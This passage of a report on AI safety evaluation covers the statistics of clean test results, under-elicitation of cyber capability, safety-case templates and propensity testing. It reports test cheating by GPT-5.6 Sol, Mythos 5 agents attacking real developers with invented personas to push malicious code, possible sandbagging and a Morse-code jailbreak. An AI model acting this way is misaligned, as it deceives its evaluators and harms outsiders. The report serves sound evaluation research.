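Making a test larger is also an inefficient way to gain evidence. Suppose a red-team campaign would break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the model is probably acceptable, because the campaign fails against acceptable models nine times as often. By Kaur's calculation, one such failure is worth as much as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. If a campaign would instead break 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, a failure is mostly bad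 luck, and five such failures are worth less than one from the first campaign. Both campaigns break unsafe models at the same rate, so interpreting a failure also requires knowing how often the campaign would break acceptable ones.

The comparison is simpler for some capability tests. A model is very unlikely to pass Zero Energy by luck, so the false-alarm rate is close to zero, as in the Bayes example. How much a clean result shows then depends only on the test's sensitivity.

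Kaur invented the campaign percentages to show the structure and states the other assumptions openly. The harm rates come from sparse published estimates. The analysis requires roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule, because a stricter grader would count more answers as harmful and raise the rate. An adaptive search that grew more efficient as harms became rarer would move the boundary, though Kaur doubts that such a search exists. Kaur calls the mathematics elementary, and anyone can check it, but the harm rates are much harder to verify.

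The prompts also have to resemble the ones people will use. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A clean result on these prompts therefore puts no upper limit on the harm rate in ordinary use without a further argument connecting the two. The comparison doesn't show that the tests miss real attacks, because the queries came from ordinary use and attackers may well write prompts that look like AdvBench.

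### When testers have no tests for worse dangers

A test set can also fail by stopping too early. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a tester trying to notice when AI systems exceed a threshold of danger. In the model, danger is a single number from 0 to 10, and the threshold is 5. Tests cover the scale with varying density, and the tester estimates a system's danger as the highest level at which any test detects it. This estimate is a lower bound, so it is usually too low.

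The probability of missing the crossing depends on the tests between the threshold and the system's true level. If *r*(*u*) is the detection rate at danger level *u* and the system has reached level *y*, the probability that no test above the threshold detects anything is

exp(−∫₅ʸ *r*(*u*) d*u*)

In the weaker of the paper's two scenarios, the detection rate is the same at every level, and the chance of missing the crossing is just under 0.1. (A rate of 0.5 per unit of danger reproduces this, since e^(−0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.08.) In the paper's next case, the detection rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the testers lacked the resources to build harder tests. The chance of missing the crossing rises to 0.4, even though the detection rate at the threshold and just above it is unchanged. If the threshold is higher, where the detection rate is already low, the chance exceeds 0.8.

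Losing the harder tests matters because they provide most of the second chances to detect a system. With a rate of 0.5, a system at level 6, just past the threshold, escapes detection about 61 percent of the time. A tester with a full set of tests makes up for this later, because systems set off harder tests as they grow more dangerous. Without those tests, a system missed early tends to stay undetected, and it may be far past the threshold while its clean results still look like those of a system just below it.

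Putting all the effort into the hardest tests doesn't solve the problem. When Bova and colleagues reversed the detection rates, so that testing was thin up to level 6 and dense beyond it, the tester had little idea how dangerous systems were becoming until those systems had passed the threshold. They recommend splitting a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

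The 0.1 and 0.4 come from a toy model and are not estimates of a real institute's error rates. The model assumes that danger runs along one scale and that tests never produce false alarms, and neither is true of real testing. Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice and that detection rates are hard to infer from published evaluations. They considered reports by two private evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, and decided that they couldn't yet fit the model to them. The direction of the effect still seems likely to hold outside the model. An institute with no test for the next level of danger loses some of its ability to notice the present one.

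### The older argument about ultra-reliable software

Engineers had a similar argument in the early 1990s about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure. A tiny failure rate likewise leaves a real chance of failure when a model is used ten million times.

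That same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to check such a figure by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission fails about once in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A good estimate would take even longer, because one failure is hardly enough to base it on.

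Butler and Finelli also examined ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear, plot the falling failure rate and extrapolate to the rate needed. They tried this with data from an experiment on six programs, and for one of them the trend reached the target only after 23 bugs had been removed. Finding the last of those would take about 340,000 years. Another is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, since a shared failure should be extremely rare if the versions fail independently. But when other researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

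Rare shared failures are also very hard to notice. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, two versions fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably not produce a single joint failure. An engineer who took the absence of joint failures as proof that the versions fail independently would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion through Bayes' rule. If a program has run for *t* hours without failing, and the observer began with no opinion about its reliability, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another *t* hours. By the same reasoning, after 300 clean trials of a model, the odds are about even that the next 300 will all be clean. To claim a median of a billion hours until the next failure, the observer needs either a billion hours of testing or a very strong prior belief in the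 program's reliability. In their example, an engineer who wants a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must believe before testing that the median is already close to a million.

A good track record is not enough to supply that belief. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects, and we start from ignorance about its success rate, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is about 92 percent, which is encouraging but far below the certainty that a one-in-a-billion claim requires. Adding a long clean test helps somewhat, but not enough to close the gap. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a frontier model whose abilities have just jumped.

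Looking back on these papers in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the claim and how much confidence the claim needs. They denied that they had meant to set a fixed limit, though people have sometimes read the papers that way. Faster computers had also made very long simulated tests practical. Once the number of trials is no longer the obstacle, they wrote, other doubts limit what the tests can show, such as whether the testing software and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy. A tester who asks a model a million questions and grades the answers automatically has the same problem. If the grader doesn't detect some type of harmful answer, a million clean results are no evidence that the model never gives answers of that type.

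They still thought their basic message held. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepted that testing can bound the rate of unsafe failures, but said that in practice the bound is not low enough for systems like avionics. In 2025, Strigini asked in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* what regulators should make of expensive analyses that support very low accident probabilities and "are so often wrong". The 2011 article recommends saying so when the evidence cannot show that a system meets the requirement. A government can then refuse the system, or set a less demanding requirement and defend it openly as a political decision about acceptable risk.

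Frontier models are easier to test than flight software in one respect, because nobody has set a one-in-a-billion standard for them, and a few hundred clean trials are quite informative about a harm that appears once in a hundred uses. They are harder to test in other respects because, unlike flight software, they have no specification that defines failure, and some users try to make them fail.

### Searching where harm is likely

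Expert testers can reasonably object to much of this arithmetic because they don't choose prompts at random. They deliberately look for failures, try whatever worked on the last model, and follow up on a partly successful attempt until it works or clearly fails. Their trials are therefore not independent, and a clean result from a determined search should count for more than one from the same number of random prompts.

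Testing where harm is most likely can often support a stronger claim than the same number of random trials. Suppose harm is 1,000 times as likely in the places the testers search as in ordinary use. Three hundred clean, independent trials in those places put an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate there, and therefore 1 in 100,000 on the rate in ordinary use. A random sample would need 300,000 trials to support the same claim. But the bound for ordinary use depends heavily on the factor of 1,000, and the clean result provides no evidence for that factor. If the testers searched in the wrong place, the true factor might be less than one.

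*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs if the user asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. Tests in plain English would not have revealed this, however many trials the testers ran or how skilfully they chose their words. The paper also says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

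The loss of independence also reduces the number of trials testers can count. An expert who sends 100 messages, each shaped by the reply to the last, has in Kaur's terms run one trial. A second trial requires somebody else to start from scratch. If five experts each run a separate campaign and all five fail, the zero-failure bound on the success rate of such a campaign is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 percent. Here *n* is five, the number of campaigns, and it would be a serious mistake to use the number of messages instead, which may be in the thousands.

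Testers who measured the rate of a harm in the most dangerous areas can fairly discount that rate when the concern is ordinary users coming across the harm by accident. They should not discount it for a capable attacker, who will search those same areas and may have months to do so when the testers had days.

Some researchers have tried to learn more from each trial than whether it produced a harmful answer, because a prompt that produced none may still have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates this probability for each prompt and extrapolates from the highest estimates to the much larger number of prompts a model will meet in use. This could warn of a harm that never appeared in the test, which the zero-failure bound cannot do. The method requires the test prompts to represent later ones and the trend among the highest estimates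 to continue beyond the data. Butler and Finelli would have recognised the risk in extrapolating this way. The paper acknowledges that both its forecasts and direct searches for rare behaviours rest on assumptions, and proposes weighing the two against each other. The forecasts also become easier to check after release, when real use shows whether the trend is holding.

Testers can measure how good a search is most directly by trying it on a model known to have the hazard. If they find the hazard nine times out of ten, they can use that estimate of sensitivity in Bayes' rule to calculate how much a clean result on the next model should count. Kaur calls a model with a known hazard a positive control and says that laboratories routinely build them but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. The estimate applies to the new model only if that model is about as easy to test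 as the control. If the new model detects that it is being tested and hides the hazard, and the control did not, the true sensitivity will be lower than the testers think.

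## Why testers may miss a capability that is there

A model can fail a task for many reasons other than inability, such as misreading a vague prompt, running out of tokens or declining to try. If testers record such a failure as inability, they have under-elicited the model, meaning they report less than it can do. Short deadlines make this more likely, because much elicitation work can't start until testers have access to the model. UK AISI, for example, can only settle its final prompts and tool settings then.

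### GPT-4 Turbo and the buffer overflows

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. Some tasks required the model to exploit a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes more data than the space reserved for it can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.05 out of 1 on these tasks. Meta's researchers concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

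Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought that Meta had made the tasks unrealistically difficult. The model received a whole source file and had to reply with a single string that would break the program. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct a near miss. Glazunov and Brand built a framework called Naptime, which gave the model a code browser, a Python interpreter, a debugger and up to 16 steps per attempt. GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.71 with one attempt at each task and 1.00 with ten. (People often quote these figures as percentages of tasks. They are average scores with half marks for partial solutions, so 0.71 need not mean that the model solved 71 percent of the tasks.)

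| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

All the scores in the table come from Glazunov and Brand's own runs, so GPT-4 Turbo starts at 0.02 rather than Meta's 0.05. Twenty attempts with the original prompt raised its score only to 0.20. Every solution in those runs was partial, so the score would probably have levelled off at around 0.50 with more attempts. Naptime's tools greatly raised the scores of the two stronger models but did little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that the tools revealed an ability the stronger models already had rather than simply doing the work for them.

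Even so, Glazunov and Brand thought that such systems needed substantial progress before they could make much difference to a security researcher's daily work. A few months later, Google Project Zero (2024) announced that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. (The system had changed by then, so this isn't evidence about GPT-4 Turbo.)

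### Prompts and tools

Meta's prompt didn't tell the model that it had to exploit a memory bug. Glazunov and Brand's prompt didn't either, until they read the logs and saw that the omission was holding back the smaller models. When they added one sentence stating the goal, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. A tester who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect the prompt. Finding a fault like this requires time to read transcripts, perhaps a day or two for a small set of tasks.

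Testers will overestimate a model's capability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

Building good tools takes much longer than writing good prompts. Project Zero had been working on Naptime since mid-2023, about a year before it published these scores. An institute can build its tools before a model arrives, but they may not suit every model. Glazunov and Brand tried to test models from the French company Mistral, but couldn't get them to work reliably in the multi-step set-up and left the results out. A team with a launch date to meet might have published low scores instead, and readers could not have told whether the models lacked the capability or the set-up didn't suit them.

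### Token budgets

Until late 2025, stopping a model early seldom changed the result of a cyber test, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens mainly added to the cost. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular and published in March 2026, reported that recent models could instead make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers usually allowed. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million let the models solve about 8 percent more of the institute's tasks. The success rate rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the token limit.

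In July, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the length of cyber task that the leading models could complete 80 percent of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made the trend for the past year's models about 60 percent steeper, because newer models gained more from it. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step range, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

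A fixed token limit affects long tasks most because they need the most tokens. The institute estimates that a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long one. A low limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks, which are often the ones a government worries about.

A larger token budget doesn't always help much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports results from seven sets of tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the gain varied widely between models. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million on the programming tests in SWE-Bench Pro added 0.3 points, as did raising it from 16,000 to 10 million on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. UK AISI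 thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see whether it succeeds.

Testers can check whether they stopped too early by plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still climbing at the limit, the final score is only a lower bound. A flat curve is more reassuring, but a timeout or a cap on the number of steps can flatten it artificially. UK AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", below which a failure would be weak evidence about what the model can do.

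Time is a bigger obstacle than money for tests of this size. With the 50-million-token limit, UK AISI's average run cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would come to about $3,550, which even CAISI could afford. But GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a team with four days could fit in only two such runs one after the other. Even if it ran many copies at once, it would have just one chance to improve the set-up using what it learned from the first batch.

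### Too few attempts

Testers who make a single attempt will usually miss an ability that shows up one time in five, and even with ten independent attempts they would miss it about 11 percent of the time. In the Naptime tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.40 with one attempt and 0.96 with ten. The ten-attempt score is the relevant one if an attacker can try ten times and keep whichever attempt works.

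A model can also submit several answers within one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, allowing this raised scores by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the testers told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they didn't. Testers should choose between such numbers based on the feedback a real user would get. A hacker usually learns at once whether an exploit worked, but someone following laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks.

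Repeating attempts takes computing time but little extra staff time, especially if testers concentrate the repeats where they are needed. UK AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops once estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Refusals that look like inability

A grader that gives zero for a wrong answer will usually give zero for a refusal too. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, showed how much capability this could hide. They gave four models about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which touched on dangerous knowledge but almost never triggered a refusal. They then had a language model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe.

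OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each complied with only 10 to 15 percent of the unsafe requests. On the multiple-choice questions, o1 scored 70 to 75 percent and Gemini about 45 percent. A tester who had used only the open-ended requests and counted refusals as failures would have missed most of this difference. Multiple-choice scores are a rough proxy for the ability to help make a weapon, but they show that o1's refusals hid more knowledge than Gemini's did.

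More staff time helps a little, because testers can read the answers and count refusals separately, or reword the questions as Bowen and colleagues did. But the direct solution is a helpful-only version of the model, which only the developer can supply. Testers should check that this version works as described. Bowen and colleagues point out that in one of Meta's later tests, models supposedly running "without guardrails" kept refusing.

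### No fine-tuning

Sometimes a model performs well at a task only after additional training (fine-tuning) on examples of it. Testers who can't fine-tune the model, or don't have time to, will miss that capability. UK AISI's study of seven sets of tests deliberately used only simple methods (larger budgets, summaries of earlier work and repeated answers), so even its best scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

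Fine-tuning requires the developer's permission and good examples. For a cyber test, experts would have to collect or produce records of successful attacks, which could take weeks. An institute can do much of this before it gets access to a model. It would still have to train the model, check that the training worked and rerun the tests, which may not be possible with only a few days of access.

### Faults in the test

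CyberSecEval 2 also had harder tasks in which the model had to corrupt a program's memory and crash it. Memory errors don't always cause a crash, so a correct answer could go unrecorded. Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that catches such errors as they happen. With the same prompt and a single attempt, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.12 to 0.26. Naptime's other tools raised it to 0.32, so 14 points of the 20-point improvement came from repairing the test.

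(These figures exclude another fault, which had made some tasks too easy. Many of the programs crashed if they received an unexpected character, so the model didn't have to find the intended bug. Once Glazunov and Brand had removed this shortcut, GPT-4 Turbo's best score with Naptime fell from 0.76 to 0.55. Debugging can lower a result as well as raise it.)

Infrastructure failures can also cut a test short. Mathur reports that one ended one of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy early, and UK AISI left that run out of its count. If the institute had counted it as a failure, the result would have been 11 out of 12 instead of 11 out of 11, and the lower bound of the 95 percent interval would have fallen from 72 percent to 62 percent. This would hardly have changed anyone's view of Astra. But if a model succeeds about one time in ten, the interrupted run might have been its only success. Testers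 have to read the logs to find out why each run ended, which is easy to skip when the report is due.

### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave the private evaluator METR unusually good access for its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). METR still couldn't produce a result it trusted, because the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

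METR measures a 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It calculated this in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The choice between the first and last rules changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. The interval around the first estimate, which reflects sampling error, spans a factor of 8. A reader who saw only the 11.3 hours and its interval would rule out 270 hours. METR's tests of other models have had narrower intervals. For OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than 5.

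Discarding the cheating attempts avoids deciding how to count them, but it removed all the data for several long tasks. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work, so sampling error matters more here than the scoring rule. METR doesn't regard any of the three estimates as robust. The Decoder points out that only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take at least 16 hours, and that an earlier evaluation had put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore ranks either below Mythos Preview or far above it, depending on the scoring rule.

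When a model cheats on a task, testers don't learn whether it could have done the task honestly. If they mark the attempt as a failure, they treat missing evidence as inability, and if they mark it as a success, they may credit the model with a skill it lacks. Breaking into the test is evidence of a skill, but usually a different one. With more time, testers could close the loopholes, reword the instructions and run the tasks again. METR believes that cheating rates depend partly on the prompts, so rewording might help. METR instead used the long-term trend and scores from other tests, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

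### Can any test set an upper bound?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that testers cannot solve this problem by being more thorough. An untried method might always do better, and testers have no principled way to tell whether they have seen a model's best performance. A model that has only some of the skills needed for an attack, or narrowly fails at all of them, might also learn what it lacks from the material it sees while it works. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that testers cannot set an upper bound on capability by observing behaviour. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's performance on CyberSecEval 2.

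The argument seems right that testing cannot put an unconditional upper bound on a model's capabilities. But when a test is known to be highly sensitive, a negative result can still make it much less likely that the model has the capability. Barnett and Thiergart would reply that testers rarely know how sensitive their tests are, and the CyberSecEval scores show how badly a reasonable-looking test can perform.

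In reply to Barnett and Thiergart, Bowen and colleagues propose treating test results as lower bounds and making decisions with a conservative safety margin. The margin would have to cover the gap between what the testers elicited and what others will elicit later, and nobody knows the size of that gap. Past gaps give some idea. For example, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million multiplied the leading models' time horizon by about seven. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a margin based on last year's models may be too small for this year's. A safety margin is sensible if someone keeps measuring how large it needs to be.

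A related response is to set the danger threshold low, so that a model could do somewhat better than it did in the test and still not be dangerous. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, recommend this to protect against improvements that testers don't know about. It works best when the test is much easier than the real attack, as in the CyberSecEval exercises, which always contained a bug that the model always reached by typing input. Even a perfect score left Glazunov and Brand unconvinced that the model could do serious security research. But models will cross a low threshold long before they are dangerous, and a developer may then want to raise it.

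Fine-tuning is a more direct check. If the testers train a model on good examples of a task and it still fails, a bad prompt is no longer a likely explanation. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work for known kinds of vulnerability, but there are no examples to train on for an attack that no human has discovered. Goemans and colleagues add that a hostile state might have better examples than the testers, such as a private database of vulnerabilities. The model might also fail to learn the method in the examples even though it could have succeeded with its own. The check is therefore most useful for attacks that experts already understand well.

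The most promising reply is to make a narrower claim, such as that an attacker who spends up to $60 per attempt and uses publicly available tools is unlikely to get the model to complete a given attack. Barnett and Thiergart grant that testers could in principle assess misuse if they were better than attackers at drawing out dangerous capabilities, but doubt that testers currently are. Testers might need advantages such as fine-tuning access or models without safety training, and the developer would have to prevent attackers from stealing the model. Testers can probably draw out more capabilities than amateurs can, but perhaps not more than a hostile state can.

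Testers can test part of this narrower claim by measuring success at several budgets. Irregular has proposed calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs $200, which many criminals could pay. If the success rate stays at zero up to a budget well beyond what the attacker can afford, and timeouts don't explain the failures, a government has some reason to feel reassured about that attacker. That reassurance weakens as tokens become cheaper and tools improve. It is weaker still for a model that anyone can download, because attackers have much the same access as the testers and can take as long as they like.

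None of this establishes an upper limit on what a model might do on its own initiative. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model acting this way could use abilities that no human evaluator had elicited, so an attacker's resources don't matter for this risk. The model might also deliberately underperform during the test.

### A safety case for cyber inability

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and UK AISI, provide a template that a developer could use to argue that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. Because the argument is about inability, it has to hold even if the model has no safeguards. The template divides the main claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. It also lists "defeaters", which are reasons why the evidence might not support the claim.

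The first step separates conventional cyberattacks from novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that the AI model would not make this person as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level up. The template concentrates on the easiest risk models, on the theory that an AI model that can't help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with difficult ones.

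Nobody can safely test the model on real infrastructure, so the developer uses proxy tasks. In the example, these are two sets of hacking exercises, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. If the model scores below the apprentice's level on both, and the tasks and testing were adequate, the developer can claim that the model lacks the capability.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeaters |
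|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed the relevant attacks | Risk modelling by, or checked by, outside experts | Governments keep some attack methods secret |
| The exercises and pass marks reflect real attacks | Experiments with people of different skill levels; expert judgment | Developers may choose tasks the model fails; combined scores may not capture everything it can do |
| The testers drew out enough of the model's ability | Written records and transcripts, with independent review; fine-tuning results; monitoring of the best public methods | Other people may keep better methods private; states may have better training data |

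The amount of elicitation the template requires depends on the attacker. For the most demanding cases, testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work yields little. The testing behind CyberSecEval 2's original score of 0.05 would not have met this standard, because adding tools raised the score enormously. Meeting the standard takes time, because testers need several rounds of improvement, and before that someone must measure how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same exercises. Goemans and colleagues warn that a lack of reliable data on human performance makes a case less credible.

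Goemans and colleagues mark three of the template's claims as assumptions unsupported by evidence. One is that conventional and novel attacks together cover every possible attack. This is true by definition, but it puts everything unfamiliar into the novel category, for which the template has no capability test. The developer instead promises to monitor for new attacks after release and to withdraw the model in an emergency. They concede that the harm could happen too fast for the developer to respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

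Another assumption is that only the choice of proxy tasks and their pass marks matter. If something else also matters, such as the absence of defenders who would respond to an intruder, the tasks could be a poor guide to real attacks even when there is good evidence for both the choice of tasks and the pass marks.

The last assumption is that under-elicitation has only two key sources, too little effort by the testers and deliberate underperformance by the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating doesn't fit easily into either. METR put considerable effort into the test and the model was trying to score well, yet METR's usual scoring rule may still have understated its ability. Independent reviewers might notice a problem like this, but they would have to choose a scoring rule themselves because the template doesn't provide one.

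A developer would struggle to make the inability argument about hacking for the strongest models of late 2026. The argument has to be true even with safeguards off, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* reports that both models solved Zero Energy with their cyber safeguards off. Their developer has to argue instead that the safeguards will hold or that the models will not misuse the ability.

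## Testing how a model behaves, not only what it can do

A model that can break into a network may never do so unless someone asks it to. Researchers call what a model tends to do, when nobody tells it to misbehave, its propensity, and they distinguish this from its capability. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, use the distinction to break down the risk of scheming, which is a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend:

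P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(it can scheme) × P(it will, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it does)

Capability tests mostly provide evidence about the first and last factors, and propensity tests about the middle one. As models become more capable, the first factor approaches 1, so the safety argument has to rely more on the other two. In 2024, Balesni and colleagues thought the science behind the middle factor was too immature to make it a core part of a safety case.

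### Why a clean result about behaviour is weaker

In a capability test, the tester tells the model what to do and helps it do it. In a propensity test, the tester sets up a situation in which the model might misbehave and sees what it does, because an instruction to misbehave would mostly measure obedience. The result may not carry over to other situations. A model that respects its limits on an easy task may ignore them on a hard one, whereas a model that can exploit a flaw in one simulated network can probably exploit it in another.

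UK AISI's usual propensity test has the model work as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, where it has chances to sabotage safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, but presents this as only initial evidence. The study covered a limited set of scenarios, and a model might commit sabotage only when it was highly confident of escaping detection, or after some trigger that the test didn't include.

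The test also had no positive control, meaning a confirmed case of sabotage on which to calibrate its automatic grader. This made the grader hard to tune, and its sensitivity is unknown. The grader flagged some transcripts as sabotage, but when people checked a subset of these, all were false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also often openly refused to do the research, and they could not sabotage tasks they had refused.

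UK AISI ran the same suite on GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and again found no sabotage, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In a different evaluation, the institute found that Astra attacked software unrelated to its task. The first result did not rule out this behavior because the two tests covered different situations.

### The 122 runs of July 2026

UK AISI had seen similar behaviour two months earlier, while comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models on the ranges, in 122 runs. The agents had live internet access so that they could download tools, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet across 10 of the runs, some aimed at real people and organisations.

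| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

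The 9 out of 43 figure is not a reliable estimate of Mythos 5's propensity to do this, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. The zeros for the five other models are also weak evidence. Each model had about nine runs, and nine runs without such an action, even if independent, are compatible with a rate as high as 28 percent.

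An offline test would have missed these actions. Without internet access, the agent would have failed the challenge or found another solution, and a failure would have looked like an ordinary lack of ability. The live runs also showed how real people responded. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. UK AISI wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on human vigilance.

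The runs also revealed a weakness in the institute's procedures, because it was not monitoring the evaluation itself. The behaviour began on 25 July, and nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers. The institute is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour, since earlier cases may have gone unreported because nobody was checking for them.

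Anthropic carried out a search of this kind after four incidents in which Claude was told it was in an offline simulation but was in fact connected to the internet. A first scan of old transcripts flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. If those four were typical, we could be 95 percent confident that the search catches at least 47 percent of such incidents, but they may have been the easiest to find.

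UK AISI could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. A mistake in the task prompt led some agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But some misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. It was also unclear what the agents believed about their situation. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent in the most serious case reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the project, was probably real, yet apparently concluded that the developers were part of the test. The institute's technical report, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, leaves open how far the agent recognised that it was acting against real people.

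### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

UK AISI could not responsibly repeat the July runs hundreds of times to measure how often the behaviour occurs. When it tested Zero Energy later in the year, it kept the internet off, as Mathur reported, so those runs don't show whether the Astra models would have attacked outsiders. To study that behaviour safely, UK AISI built a simulation based on recent cases of models attacking real open-source projects.

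In the simulation, Astra has to solve a hard cybersecurity challenge. Earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The model can't actually reach any network, and other language models generate simulated responses to its actions. The testers again switched off the cyber classifiers and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the target relies on.

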